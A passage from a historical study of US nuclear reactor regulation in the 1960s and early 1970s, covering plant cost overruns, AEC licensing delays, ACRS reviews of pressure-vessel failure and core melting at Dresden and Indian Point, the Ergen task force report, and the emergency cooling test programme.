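| January 1967 | 122 | – |
| January 1968 | 129 | 148 |
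| January 1969 | 141 | 148 |
| March 1970 | 160 | 171 |
| January 1971 | 188 | 194 |
| January 1972 | 213 | 237 |
| January 1973 | 277 | 319 |
| January 1975 | 328 | 448 |
| April 1976 | 429 | 539 |

Both groups ended at about three and a half times their first estimate, but the last rows exaggerate the typical overrun because the averages drop plants once they enter service, which leaves the slowest projects. By April 1976 the 1966 average seems to have rested on only four units, ranging from Browns Ferry 2 at $251 to Salem 1 in New Jersey at $619. Among plants complete by January 1977, the average had risen less, from about $125 to $240 for those ordered in 1966 and from about $150 to $365 for those ordered in 1967. The true cost of the turnkey units in these averages comes from an engineering model. These averages understate the typical overrun because they leave out unfinished plants.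 A typical 1966 order therefore probably cost between two and three and a half times its first estimate. Browns Ferry 2 was near the bottom of that range, at a little over twice.

General inflation explains part of the rise. Between 1967 and 1976, construction prices rose by 88 percent, and the interest rate on the safest corporate bonds rose from 5.5 to 8.4 percent. Montgomery and Quirk estimate that these trends alone would have roughly doubled the cost of nuclear plants. Doubling accounts for $122 of the $307 increase for the 1966 orders, or 40 percent, and $148 of the $391 increase for the 1967 orders, or 38 percent. The true share is probably lower, because utilities spent much of the money well before 1976, when prices were lower.

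The rest came from causes peculiar to nuclear plants, and these causes changed over time. From January 1967 to March 1970 the estimate for the 1966 orders rose by 31 percent, while construction prices rose by about 13 percent. Montgomery and Quirk attributed most of the extra cost in these years to bottlenecks, since a few factories and a limited number of skilled workers suddenly had dozens of reactors to build. The Joint Committee had warned in 1967 that manufacturers might deliver late, and Babcock and Wilcox did lack the capacity to meet its delivery dates. In March 1970 *Electrical World* published a survey of the causes of delay. Labour trouble had affected 28 plants, licensing 25, late pressure vessels 21, and public opposition and construction problems 16 each. The survey only partly supports the bottleneck explanation, because labour disputes can have causes unrelated to a shortage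 of workers.

After 1970, regulation and design changes became more important causes of rising costs. From March 1970 to April 1976 the cost estimate for the 1966 orders rose by 168 percent, while construction prices rose by 67 percent, though the first figure is inflated because finished plants dropped out of the average. In 1971 a federal court ruled, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, that the AEC had to consider all of a reactor's environmental effects before licensing it. *Electrical World* estimated that by October 1972, 48 plants had suffered construction delays since the ruling's effects became apparent. A 1974 AEC study calculated that safety and environmental changes required between 1971 and 1973 added about $90 per kilowatt to the cost of a 1,000 MWe plant ordered in 1973. Nobody seems to have made the same calculation for plants ordered in 1966 and already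 under construction.

Some of the design changes corrected plans that were inadequate from the start. The AEC's first published cost estimate, commissioned in March 1968, put a 1,000 MWe plant at about $135 per kilowatt. The study assumed no inflation, used an unrealistically low interest rate and left out some materials. A second study in June 1969 raised the figure to $250, partly because it added safety systems that the first had omitted, and a third in January 1971 raised it to $350. Montgomery and Quirk also find some evidence that faulty original designs caused delays and rebuilding at Indian Point 2 and at Surry 1 in Virginia.

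Bupp, in an earlier study with colleagues at MIT, gave the largest role to intervenors, the outside groups that challenged plants at licensing hearings. Montgomery and Quirk accept this for the years after 1970, when such groups won new rules that applied to every plant. They doubt it holds for the late 1960s, and they know of no case in which a challenge led a licensing board to refuse a permit. The causes are also hard to separate, because a new safety rule may require more steel and labour but can also delay the plant, and the utility then pays more interest and buys its remaining equipment at higher prices.

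### The load on the regulator

At the end of 1965, twelve commercial units were at some stage between a construction permit application and commercial operation. At the end of 1970 there were 85, an increase of about 600 percent. The AEC's regulatory staff grew by 59 percent from 1964 to 1971, from 339 to 540. The Division of Reactor Licensing had 32 engineers to review applications in 1964 and more than twice as many by the end of 1967. Its director, Peter Morris, complained in November 1966 that his staff was "swamped". The AEC issued construction permits for one unit in 1965, 14 in 1967 and 24 in 1968.

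Shortly before the rush, the AEC was looking for ways to speed up licensing. In January 1965 it appointed a seven-member panel under William Mitchell, its former general counsel. All the members except Manson Benedict, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, worked for or advised nuclear utilities and manufacturers. The panel praised the existing reviews but found that a permit took at least a year, which it said "penalizes the economic position of nuclear power". To cut the time to about six months, it recommended that the ACRS choose which applications to examine instead of reviewing every one, and that the licensing boards, which held the public hearings, not conduct technical reviews of their own. After its staff and the Joint Committee objected to a complete ban on the boards' reviews, the AEC applied the ban only to uncontested hearings.

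The panel's target soon became unrealistic. Montgomery and Quirk give the average time from application to permit, by the year in which the utility applied:

| Year of application | Uncontested (months) | Contested (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 8.7 | 13.8 |
| 1967 | 13.7 | 13.0 |
| 1968 | 16.0 | 31.3 |
| 1969 | 41.0 | 25.0 |
| 1970 | 28.3 | 40.8 |

Some of the averages are based on very few cases, and the 1969 average for uncontested applications is based on a single plant. Even so, uncontested applications took far longer at the end of the period than at the beginning, so opponents cannot have caused all of the delay. Some of the later applications also had to meet the new environmental requirements.

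TVA received its permit for the first two units at Browns Ferry near the start of the rush. Nobody contested the application, and the process took ten months, including two that the ACRS added by asking about the diesel generators that would supply emergency power.

Utilities complained about the longer reviews, since by 1967 they had to allow about seven years to plan, build and start a nuclear plant. The staff replied that the new applications were more numerous and more complicated than those for small plants, and that most arrived incomplete or with technical faults. In November 1967 Morris told the annual meeting of the Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's association, that his division could issue an uncontested permit within seven months if it received a "perfect application", though it had never seen one.

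## How the Dresden and Indian Point reviews ended reliance on containment

Some of the extra review time came from a safety problem the reviewers themselves had found. While examining two reactors in Illinois and one on the Hudson River in 1965 and 1966, the ACRS concluded that a severe accident in a large reactor might break the containment open. Until then, the committee and the AEC staff had expected the containment to hold no matter what happened to the core, unless someone had left a door open. The AEC had relied on the same expectation when it wrote its reactor siting rule.

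### The siting rule of 1962

Before 1962 the AEC judged each reactor site individually. By then it had received proposals for plants within 25 miles of Pittsburgh and New York, according to *The Commercial Demand is Born*, an online history. In April 1962 it adopted a general rule that tied a reactor's distance from people to the radiation dose they might receive in an accident.

Under the rule, the owner had to control an exclusion area around the reactor. A person standing at its edge for the first two hours of an accident could receive no more than 25 rem, a unit of radiation dose, to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid gland, which collects iodine. A low population zone surrounded this area, with few enough residents that the authorities could protect them in an emergency. The same dose limits applied at the zone's outer edge, but for the whole time the radioactive cloud took to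 pass. The nearest town of more than about 25,000 people had to be at least one and a third times as far from the reactor as that outer edge.

In a companion document, TID-14844, AEC staff explained how to calculate the distances. They assumed an accident that released into the containment all of the core's radioactive gases (such as xenon and krypton), half of its iodine, and 1 percent of its solid fission products, the fragments left when uranium atoms split. Half of the released iodine would stick to surfaces inside the building. The rest would leak out of the containment at 0.1 percent a day.

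A release that large implies much of the core has melted, yet the staff assumed the containment building stayed intact. They treated core melting and containment strength as independent. By their figures, an intact building lets out about a thousandth of the airborne iodine on the first day, while a building that bursts could let out most of it. The calculated distances therefore protected people only if the containment held.

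The required distance grew with the reactor's power because a larger core holds more radioactive material. In still night air, the concentration in a drifting cloud falls roughly as distance to the power of 1.5, which gives an approximate formula:

required distance ∝ (reactor power × share of the material that escapes)^(2/3)

If nothing else changes, a reactor five times as powerful needs 2.9 times the distance from people. But if its owner installs filters and sprays that remove 90 percent of the iodine, its power times the share of iodine that escapes is half the smaller reactor's. On paper, the larger reactor can then stand closer to people, at 63 percent of the distance required for the smaller one.

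The AEC gave applicants credit for such equipment, and utilities used that credit to site large reactors nearer to their customers. The effect lasted well beyond the 1960s. In a 1976 letter reprinted by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the ACRS reviewed two reactors of 3,579 MWt each for Montague, Massachusetts, with an exclusion radius of about half a mile and a low population zone of only 2.5 miles.

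### Ravenswood and the trust in safeguards

Consolidated Edison, New York City's electric utility, took this reasoning furthest when it proposed a reactor at Ravenswood, in Queens, across the East River from Manhattan. *Invaluable Reactor Safety Reference* (Lochbaum 2014) describes how the proposal raised the awkward question of why the reactors the AEC approved, if safe enough for the countryside, were not safe enough for New York. The AEC never had to answer formally because, by Lochbaum's account, the company withdrew its application in late 1963 and decided to build a second reactor at Indian Point, up the Hudson.

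The AEC's reviewers did not think equipment could yet replace distance so completely. Herbert Kouts, who chaired the ACRS in 1964, told Seaborg that safeguards used to justify shorter distances had to be "extraordinarily reliable". But some safeguards were hard to test fully, since a realistic test meant wrecking a reactor. The AEC's laboratories had studied how radioactive material escapes from melting fuel using samples of no more than thirty grams. Walker reports that ACRS members doubted whether these experiments proved anything about an accident in a working plant. In 1963 the committee asked for larger tests and noted that utilities were increasingly using safeguards to justify sites that would otherwise be unacceptable.

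The AEC increased its spending on safety research from about $24 million in fiscal year 1963 to an estimated $35.4 million in 1966. Its most important project was a small test reactor in which engineers would drain the cooling water and let the core melt inside a containment. In 1963 officials hoped to have this reactor ready by 1965. By the summer of 1965 they did not expect the melting test before April 1969. An outside advisory panel complained that this schedule meant the test could not settle any siting question until the early 1970s.

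Nobody at the top of the agency treated the delay as urgent. In late 1965 John Swartout, who coordinated the safety research, reported that the commissioners mainly wanted to prove reactors safe enough to put in cities. The regulators and reactor developers on his committee thought this goal was not yet achievable and was a poor reason for the research.

### The pressure vessel at Dresden 2

Early in 1965 the Commonwealth Edison Company announced a second reactor at its Dresden site, in a rural area fourteen miles from Joliet, Illinois, and forty miles from Chicago. The utility gave the reactor's capacity as 715 MWe (later lists give about 809), considerably more than any plant the AEC had licensed. Several members of the ACRS thought that utilities might later propose the design for city sites, so they reviewed it with that in mind and concentrated on the pressure vessel.

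A larger core needs a wider vessel, and a wider vessel needs a thicker wall. For a simple cylinder, engineers estimate the thickness as

wall thickness = internal pressure × radius ÷ stress that the steel can safely carry

so doubling the radius at the same pressure doubles the thickness. Reactor vessels of the time had walls three to ten inches thick. Thicker steel is harder to make uniform and to inspect for hidden flaws, and a crack in it is more likely to run suddenly, because the surrounding metal keeps the steel at the crack's tip from stretching.

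Radiation made this worry more serious. Neutrons from the core knock atoms in the steel out of place, which over the years raises the temperature below which the steel snaps instead of stretching. C. Rogers McCullough, a former chairman of the ACRS, told a symposium in April 1965 that research on such effects had only recently begun. Some American and British tests suggested that under certain conditions a vessel might break rapidly even at its normal operating temperature.

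McCullough also questioned the industry's best argument, that pressure vessels had an excellent record over the previous fifty years. He attributed that record partly to regular inspection, since owners examined ordinary boilers and repaired any flaws they found, but did not examine reactor vessels in this way. The record therefore covered smaller vessels that were inspected more closely, and engineers could not simply extend it to large reactors.

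The American Society of Mechanical Engineers had published a code for nuclear vessels in 1963. Experts then regarded a gross failure of a vessel as so unlikely that they designed nothing to cope with one. David Okrent, a physicist at Argonne National Laboratory and a member of the ACRS, now asked General Electric and the utility what would happen if the vessel broke. One possibility was that the bolts holding down its lid would fail and fly through the containment, perhaps followed by the lid. A more plausible danger was a long split in the wall that drained the core. A General Electric representative told the committee that the containment could survive a partial break but not a complete one.

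The members disagreed about whether a complete break was credible. They agreed to approve Dresden 2, because few people lived near it, and to send the AEC a separate letter about pressure vessels so that nobody would treat the approval as a precedent for reactors in cities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *ACRS 1965 Letter Reports* confirms that the committee dated its report on the reactor 24 November 1965, the same day as the letter.

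In the letter, the committee's chairman, W. D. Manly, called the probability of a vessel failure that breached the containment "very low". But he asked for better inspection of vessels, in the factory and during their working lives, and for more study of stress and how flaws grow. He also wanted designers to plan for a rupture by keeping flying debris from piercing the containment, cooling the core even after the vessel had broken, and trapping most of the radioactive material even if the containment failed. Manly tied these measures to the siting of large reactors near population centres.

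When the AEC released the letter, it attached its own statement for the first time, to stress that it was already expanding its safety research. Manufacturers and utilities were openly hostile. A spokesman for Babcock and Wilcox, which made reactor vessels, said that the possibility of massive failure had been "reduced to zero". Others said that the committee should have to justify its questions, and complained that its members did not trust engineering judgment. The last complaint had some force, because earlier that year the ACRS had told the AEC staff to trust engineering judgment on the earthquake design of the Bodega Bay plant in California.

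The industry's request for proof was also unreasonable in one respect. Nobody had run a thick, irradiated vessel for long, so nobody could show that one would fail, and Babcock and Wilcox could not know that the chance of failure was zero.

### What the AEC had settled by 1968

At a meeting a few weeks later, the commissioners worried that the committee's advice would delay applications and make reactors too expensive to compete with coal. The committee replied that it did not want to stop licensing and that better inspection would not be prohibitively expensive. The regulatory staff also objected, because it would not apply different safety standards in cities and the countryside. Any protection against vessel failure that it required for a city plant would therefore have to go into every plant.

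The AEC staff normally left detailed engineering codes to professional bodies, but in August 1967 it issued its own criteria for the design, fabrication, inspection and testing of reactor vessels. A group of experts from the Atomic Industrial Forum replied that some of the criteria could not be met with existing technology. The AEC described the criteria as guidelines but used them to judge applications, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers eventually adopted a number of them.

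By July 1968, when the ACRS reviewed two large reactors that Commonwealth Edison planned at Zion, Illinois, most members were satisfied with the progress on vessel quality. They were less satisfied with the protection available if a vessel broke anyway. The committee drafted a letter saying so but never sent it, and Walker could not find out why.

Okrent made the point in remarks he added to the Zion report, reprinted in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *A Compilation of Reports of The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards 1957-1984* (1985). He accepted the vessels for thinly populated sites. At Zion, where many more people lived nearby, he thought the designers should have planned from the start for a leak or split in the vessel wall. By then the design was too far along to change without long delays and high costs, so he asked the utility to study only what it could still add.

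The utility only made provision for a system that could flood the cavity around the vessel, and in 1972 the ACRS agreed to put off deciding whether to install it. Between 1965 and 1968, the AEC made a vessel failure less likely but did little to limit the consequences of one. By the time it approved the Zion design, the more ambitious protection that Okrent wanted was already impractical.

### Core melting at Dresden 3 and Indian Point 2

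In the summer of 1966 the ACRS reviewed a third reactor at Dresden and Consolidated Edison's second reactor at Indian Point. Both reviews looked easy at first. Dresden 3 was identical to Dresden 2, which the committee had just approved, and Theos Thompson, a member from MIT, predicted that his colleagues would "at long last" have an easy time. Indian Point 2, at 916 MWe, was much larger than its neighbour, but the AEC had already accepted the site. In June, members asked Commonwealth Edison and General Electric what would happen if the core melted, and neither company had a satisfactory answer.

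Engineers had always known that a core could melt if it lost its water and the emergency cooling failed. They had been confident that in a small plant the containment would hold even if molten fuel burned through the pressure vessel. The question in 1966 was whether it would also hold in a large plant, which depended largely on decay heat.

The physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner derived a simple approximation for decay heat in the 1940s. As a share of the reactor's earlier power, it is

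decay heat ÷ full power = 0.0622 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

where t is the time since shutdown and T is how long the reactor ran, both in seconds. Suppose that it ran for a year, about 31.6 million seconds. One hour after shutdown, t is 3,600, the terms in the bracket are 0.194 and 0.032, and the decay heat is 0.0622 × 0.163, or about 1 percent of full power. The table applies the formula to a core of about 700 MWt, typical of the largest plants running in the early 1960s, and to one of 3,300 MWt, roughly the size of a Browns Ferry unit.

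| Time after shutdown | Share of full power | 700 MWt core | 3,300 MWt core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.0% | 42 MW | 199 MW |
| 1 hour | 1.0% | 7.1 MW | 33 MW |
| 1 day | 0.44% | 3.1 MW | 15 MW |

The formula is only approximate, especially in the first seconds. Some textbooks use a constant of 0.066, which raises the one-hour figures to about 7.5 and 35 MW but does not change the ratio between the cores. If all the decay heat at one hour boiled water, the small core would make about 11 tonnes of steam an hour and the large one about 53.

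A containment of a given size can absorb only so much steam and heat before the pressure inside exceeds its strength. According to Walker, manufacturers did not enlarge the buildings in proportion to the cores, so there was more heat for each cubic metre of space. As a hypothetical example, if a designer moving from the 700 MWt core to the 3,300 MWt core doubled the volume of the containment, the heat per cubic metre would rise by a factor of almost 2.4.

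A large molten core is also harder to cool, because it loses heat through its surface, and surface area grows more slowly than volume. A molten mass with 4.7 times the volume but the same shape has only 2.8 times the surface, so about 1.7 times as much heat has to pass through each square metre. A small melted core might therefore solidify while a large one stayed molten.

Reactor engineers feared that molten fuel would burn through the bottom of the vessel and the thick concrete floor of the containment into the ground. They called this the "China syndrome", as if the fuel were heading for the other side of the earth. The molten fuel might also break the containment from inside, by falling into water and causing a steam explosion or by giving off gases that exploded. Nobody knew how likely each of these outcomes was.

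This possibility undermined the way the AEC had reasoned about severe accidents. In an invented example, a core melts once in 10,000 years of operation, and the containment has an independent 1 in 100 chance of being open at the time. A large release then occurs once in a million years. But if melting breaks the containment half the time, a large release occurs once in 20,000 years, or fifty times as often. To restore the original rate without a stronger containment, engineers would have to make core melting fifty times less likely.

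The companies proposed to do roughly that. General Electric had no way to stop a melted core, so it improved the equipment for preventing a meltdown. At Dresden 2 and 3, it added a system to flood the core, in addition to the sprays and injection pumps it had already planned. Westinghouse, which designed Indian Point 2, offered two independent flooding systems. It also proposed a water-cooled "core catcher" beneath the vessel to intercept and solidify molten fuel, but did not consider it a proven safeguard.

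### The letter that the committee held back

ACRS members disagreed over whether these changes were enough, and they compromised as they had on Dresden 2. They would approve both plants with the improved cooling and write to the AEC about the general problem. By mid-August Okrent, who now chaired the committee, had drafted a strong letter with his colleagues Harry Monson and Nunzio Palladino. They urged the AEC to find ways for a reactor to withstand a core melt even if its emergency cooling failed, and to make the cooling more reliable. They wanted both efforts well advanced within two years.

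The committee was not entirely consistent. In the draft, the members called existing designs adequate for remote sites but asked for more protection near population centres. As Walker observes, Indian Point was clearly not remote, yet they were willing to accept a 916 MWe reactor there if it had better cooling.

The industry was still angry about the 1965 letter, and this time the committee showed its draft to the AEC before sending it. On 8 September 1966 the commissioners asked the committee not to send it. They feared the public would misunderstand the letter, particularly because Indian Point 2 already had some local opponents, and Seaborg worried about the effect on the industry. He offered to set up a task force on core melting and emergency cooling and asked the committee to wait for its report.

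Several members protested that they had approved the two reactors on the understanding that the letter would go out. But the committee agreed to wait, because its members thought the task force was a good idea and worried that a hasty letter would support those in the industry who already considered the ACRS capricious. On 3 October a licensing board directed the staff to issue a provisional construction permit for Indian Point 2. Later that month Okrent sent Seaborg a much milder letter that put core melting and emergency cooling at the top of a list of research topics.

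The AEC staff had approved both plants with few reservations, and it had reasons besides wanting to help the industry. It considered a core melt with failed cooling highly unlikely. It also opposed reactors in cities more firmly than the ACRS did, so the committee's requests for extra protection at city sites seemed to concern plants the staff had no intention of approving. Clifford Beck, a senior regulator, said in August 1966 that city reactors would have to wait for more operating experience and for answers on vessel failure and core melting.

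Each position was reasonable, but together they meant that neither the committee nor the staff made protection against a melted core a condition of a licence. The committee wanted this protection mainly near cities. The staff would not require it there without requiring it everywhere, which they thought unnecessary.

On 5 October 1966, two of the 103 fuel assemblies partly melted in the Fermi breeder reactor on Lake Erie, the plant that the unions had fought in court. Operators were slowly raising the reactor's power when they noticed a control rod out of position, unusual temperatures and then radiation alarms. Investigators took more than a year to find the cause and remove it. Pieces of zirconium, which the designers had added to spread out molten fuel in an accident, had come loose and blocked the flow of coolant.

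The accident released little radiation. The AEC could learn little from it about large light-water reactors, because the Fermi plant was small and cooled by liquid sodium. But the accident showed that a device added for safety could cause the kind of accident it was meant to control. Okrent raised a similar concern about vessel protection at Zion two years later, when he asked that any new equipment not weaken the vessel.

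### The Ergen report

The AEC appointed William Ergen, a reactor safety expert at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and a former ACRS member, to lead the task force. Of its other members, six came from industry and five from national laboratories and research institutions that the AEC funded. The AEC asked for a report in about two months, but the task force took a year.

The group agreed early that if a reactor lost its coolant and its emergency cooling failed, the containment would probably be breached, but they disagreed about how much to trust the emergency cooling. The industry members did not want to cast doubt on plants that were already running or approved. Ergen warned the ACRS in December 1966 that the report might be too optimistic because of the group's membership. He and a minority thought many of the draft's conclusions were judgments presented as facts. They considered publishing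 a dissent, but dropped the idea when the others agreed to revisions.

The AEC then asked for changes of its own. Commissioner James Ramey feared that readers would take alarming passages out of context, and at the staff's urging Ergen's task force put more emphasis on how carefully engineers designed reactors and how unlikely severe accidents were. But the task force kept its central finding that existing knowledge was not sufficient to conclude with certainty that the containment would survive a major meltdown. In the worst case it analysed, the largest cooling pipe broke completely. Without emergency cooling, the molten core would penetrate the containment within a few hours to a few days.

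The Ergen report, published in October 1967, was the first official public statement that a loss-of-coolant accident could lead to a breach of containment. In 1964 and 1965 scientists had revised the government's study of the worst possible reactor accident, but in their worst case the radioactive material escaped because someone had left a containment door open. The AEC did not publish that revision. It published the Ergen report without drawing attention to it, leaving the findings out of the press release and withdrawing the report number, which made copies harder to obtain.

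The task force concluded that engineers could place "sufficient reliance" on existing emergency cooling. It recommended more research on the cooling systems and on molten fuel. It also recommended stricter standards for the pipes, pumps and valves that hold the cooling water, because poor design and faulty welds had already caused small leaks in running plants. It suggested only a "small-scale, tempered effort" on whether a reactor could survive a meltdown even without emergency cooling, the question that had mattered most to the ACRS.

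Both of the AEC's reviewing bodies thought the task force had been too confident. The regulatory staff told the ACRS that existing tests did not adequately show that the cooling systems would work in an accident. The ACRS wrote to Seaborg in February 1968 that the task force had done valuable work but had offered little on new designs. Some members thought the report made present arrangements sound entirely satisfactory, and they disagreed that they were.

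The task force had also paid little attention to some of the ways that cooling could go wrong. Hot zirconium, the metal around the fuel, reacts with steam well below its melting point. The reaction releases explosive hydrogen and more heat, and it can leave the metal so brittle that the core collapses and water can no longer reach all of it. Cold emergency cooling water could also crack the hot, irradiated steel of the pressure vessel, a problem Okrent raised at Zion. If such a crack went through the wall, the water would run out again.

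### How licensing changed

By the end of 1966 the AEC was concentrating on preventing a meltdown instead of containing one, though it did not formally announce a new policy. The staff kept issuing construction permits to plants with emergency cooling comparable to that of Dresden 3 or Indian Point 2, and owners of reactors under construction agreed to improve theirs. Some older plants had almost no emergency cooling, and the staff advised their owners to make studying the problem their top priority. In 1967 the AEC changed the main purpose of its planned meltdown test to finding out whether emergency cooling worked.

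The Monticello plant in Minnesota, a boiling-water reactor of 1,469 MWt, shows how much emergency cooling equipment a new plant carried by April 1967. When the ACRS reviewed it, the design had a high-pressure injection system, a low-pressure system, two core sprays and a connection that could supply river water. The committee still asked for a second diesel generator, because most of this equipment was useless without electricity. In the letter requesting this extra protection, the committee also accepted a new departure from experience, the first American reactor vessel that workers would assemble at the site instead of in a factory.

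Manufacturers complained about the cost. Robert Richards of General Electric told the staff in November 1966 that the new requirements had disturbed the industry, and he later said his company was having to design safety systems instead of power plants. James Young, head of General Electric's nuclear division, suggested that better prevention might justify spending less on equipment that limited the damage after an accident. Beck rejected the idea because the AEC could not yet call the chance of a major accident negligible.

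### Whether the reviewers were careless

Theodore Rockwell, who led an industry task force on safety research, thought the reviewers were too cautious. According to Atomic Insights, he had been technical director of the projects to build the submarine *Nautilus* and the Shippingport plant. He argued that the AEC spent too much effort on accidents with only a remote chance of happening. In February 1968 he told the ACRS and the staff that nobody could simulate an instantaneous, complete pipe break "because things don't break that way". The record up to then gave him some support, since the failures Ergen's group found in running plants were small leaks.

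But the absence of large breaks in a few small plants was little evidence that dozens of large ones would avoid them. Rockwell's argument also concerned only how often severe accidents would happen. Even if they were as rare as he believed, the ACRS's discovery meant that the AEC could no longer assume the containment would limit the harm.

One could also argue that the reviewers were not cautious enough. The AEC had approved Dresden 2 and several other large reactors before anyone pressed the question of core melting. When the ACRS did press it, the commissioners persuaded the committee to hold back its letter and then kept the Ergen report quiet. The AEC went on issuing construction permits even though it had not tested emergency cooling in a working reactor and, in 1967, did not expect to begin such tests before 1971.

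Okrent later wrote a long account of these disputes, *On the History of the Evolution of Light Water Reactor Safety* (1978). Lochbaum, who once taught reactor technology to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff, learned from it why particular emergency cooling and containment designs had changed, which he could not find in several other documents. He credits the ACRS with shaping some safety issues and settling others.

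The evidence suggests that the reviews partly succeeded. The ACRS found the failed assumption on paper, years before either reactor ran and without an accident to prompt it. Edward Teller had wanted the first reactor safety committee to find problems this way. General Electric and Westinghouse then made real improvements to their plants. The ACRS found the problem partly because it asked about reactors near cities, where a wrong assumption would do the most harm, instead of asking only whether each plant resembled the last one.

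The AEC's response was weaker. It now trusted emergency cooling for much the same reason it had trusted the containment, which was that nobody had shown how it could fail. A melted core would probably breach the containment, so much of the public's protection now depended on pumps, valves and pipes that nobody had tried in a real accident. The AEC could have slowed the issue of permits until the tests were done, but reactor orders were then at their peak, and even the ACRS did not ask it to.

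The ACRS took a more limited precaution at Zion. When it reviewed the plant for an operating licence in August 1972, it recommended holding both units to 2,760 MWt, 85 percent of full power, until the first refuelling of Unit 1, when engineers would have some operating experience and could examine the fuel. It cited "limited experience with very large high power density reactors" and some doubts about the fuel. Two members, William Stratton and William Kerr, objected in May 1973 that the committee should be willing to consider higher power sooner if the early results were good.

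In December 1974, with the Federal Energy Administration warning of possible power shortages, the AEC staff asked the committee to reconsider the 85 percent limit before the refuelling. Unit 1 had run at that limit for about three months, and its core had mostly behaved as predicted. But the plant had also had several incidents that bore on the reliability of its safety systems. In a letter signed by Stratton, now its chairman, the committee kept the limit, with an exception only for an overriding national need for the electricity.

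## The emergency cooling tests and hearings of 1970 to 1973

By 1967 the AEC was relying on emergency cooling that nobody had tried in a working reactor. The evidence that it would work came from laboratory experiments on separate parts of the problem and from computer programs that combined those parts to predict how a whole plant would behave. In late 1970 engineers in Idaho tested emergency cooling in a small model, and about 90 percent of the cooling water ran out without reaching the core.

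### The course of a large-break accident

In a pressurized-water reactor, pumps push water into the vessel through inlet pipes. The water flows down the downcomer, a ring-shaped passage beside the vessel wall, and rises through the core. It then passes through the steam generators and returns to the pumps. A plant has two to four of these loops. The AEC's worst case was a complete break in one inlet pipe, with water pouring from both ends.

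Leeper's *How safe are reactor emergency cooling systems?* (1973) describes the accident stage by stage. Leeper was president of Aerojet Nuclear, which ran the AEC's reactor tests in Idaho, so he had an interest in the answer, but his account of the physics is clear.

The water in the reactor is at about 300°C and stays liquid only because it is under high pressure. When the pipe breaks, the pressure drops, the water boils violently, and a mixture of steam and water rushes out of the break for perhaps twenty or thirty seconds. Engineers call this stage the blowdown. The chain reaction stops by itself because too little liquid water remains to slow the neutrons. Decay heat continues, starting at about 5 percent of full power by Leeper's figure.

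While a reactor runs, the center of each fuel pellet is much hotter than the cladding around it. During the blowdown, the steam around the rods carries off heat poorly, so the heat stored in the pellets spreads outward and the cladding temperature jumps. Changes in the flow then cool the rods briefly, before decay heat warms them steadily until water returns.

The first emergency water comes from accumulators, tanks under gas pressure that empty into the inlet pipes once the reactor's pressure has fallen far enough. Water that enters the broken pipe runs out through the break. Water from the unbroken pipes reaches the downcomer, where it must fall against rising steam. The steam can sweep some of it around to the break, a loss engineers call bypass. The water that gets through fills the bottom of the vessel and then rises around the hot rods, boiling and spattering. Droplets in the steam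 cool the upper part of the core before the water reaches it. Pumps then supply the core for as long as necessary.

Only gravity pushes the water up into the core. The water rises because it stands higher in the downcomer than among the rods, and a column five metres tall exerts only about half an atmosphere of pressure. Steam from the core must pass through a steam generator and a pump to reach the break. If it meets much resistance, pressure builds up above the core and holds the water down. Boiling-water reactors avoid part of this difficulty by spraying water onto the core from above, though the spray then has to get down between the rods.

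There is little time for any of this. A pressurized-water core of 3,250 MWt, the size of each unit at Zion, holds roughly 100 tonnes of uranium oxide and 20 tonnes of zirconium, and warming them by 1°C takes about 40 megajoules. Decay heat at 5 percent of full power adds about 160 megajoules a second. Without cooling, the average rod would warm by 4°C (7°F) a second, and a rod at twice the average power by about 14°F. If the hotter rod were at 1,200°F when the blowdown ended, it would pass 2,300°F in less than a minute and a half. It would actually take a little longer, because decay heat declines.

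The emergency core cooling system (ECCS) has to return water to the core before the cladding loses its shape. Gas inside a hot rod can swell the cladding and narrow the channels between rods. Steam also oxidizes the hot zirconium cladding, which can make it brittle enough to shatter when cold water hits it.

### Why the AEC had so little evidence

The ACRS had complained since 1963 that the AEC's small experiments revealed little about large plants. One member called much of the safety research programme a "man-sized boondoggle", and Theos Thompson said it was about ten years behind the times. The AEC responded by adding two larger projects, one at Oak Ridge on how radioactive material escapes from fuel and one at Hanford on containment equipment. The committee's research subcommittee doubted that either would help much. The Hanford tests used only simulated fission products, and nobody could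 judge how well the Oak Ridge tests imitated an accident until one had occurred in a real reactor.

That reactor was to be LOFT, short for Loss-of-Fluid Test, the Idaho test reactor in which the AEC had first planned to melt a core. Walker gives its size as 50 MWt, about 1.5 percent of one Zion unit. Even its supporters saw limits to what it could show. The AEC's General Advisory Committee, a panel of prominent scientists, warned in 1965 against treating a single experiment "as if it answered all questions", and Thompson worried that the AEC would apply a few results to every kind of plant.

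Under the 1967 plan, the Phillips Petroleum Company, which then ran the project, would begin with "semiscale" tests, using an electrically heated core in place of nuclear fuel. It would then test the LOFT reactor, first without nuclear fuel, then with fuel and working emergency cooling, and finally with emergency cooling that delivered water too slowly. Phillips expected to finish in September 1972. By early 1970 the AEC did not expect the final nuclear tests to begin until late 1974.

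The delays had several causes. The AEC made emergency cooling the main object of the tests, and the redesign almost halted construction for two years. Milton Shaw, who directed reactor development for the AEC, thought Phillips managed the work badly. He also insisted that the builders meet strict quality standards, so that a faulty part would not spoil an experiment. Phillips objected that a reactor built to suffer an accident did not need parts as good as a commercial plant's. Idaho National Laboratory, which took over the test station's work, says in its own history that neither Phillips nor its successor, Aerojet, could get manufacturers to deliver the main pump and heat exchangers on time.

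Safety research was also short of money. The AEC spent about $23 million a year on light-water reactor safety between 1968 and 1971, down from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s. The Bureau of the Budget, which was looking for savings during the Vietnam War, asked why the AEC needed more safety research if it was already licensing reactors as safe. The AEC and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy also wanted a commercial breeder reactor as soon as possible. Shaw cut light-water research and raised spending on breeder safety, which reached $7 million in fiscal year 1970.

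The two official histories differ somewhat on how much the cuts hurt LOFT. Walker and Wellock write that the AEC diverted money from LOFT to breeder projects. Walker's longer book reports that LOFT's own budget rose gradually while its costs also rose, and suggests that tight budgets may not have been the main reason for its delay. The cuts clearly damaged the smaller projects meant to support LOFT, since the Idaho laboratory stopped several tests and laid off researchers.

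The regulatory staff needed the results of the research but depended on Shaw's division to run it, and that division had its own reactors to develop. The staff also worked in Bethesda, Maryland, away from the rest of the agency. A joint committee of the two groups met fourteen times in 1965 without ranking the projects by importance. The manufacturers spent considerable sums on their own safety designs, but they thought the AEC should pay to answer the remaining questions, since the AEC and the ACRS had raised them.

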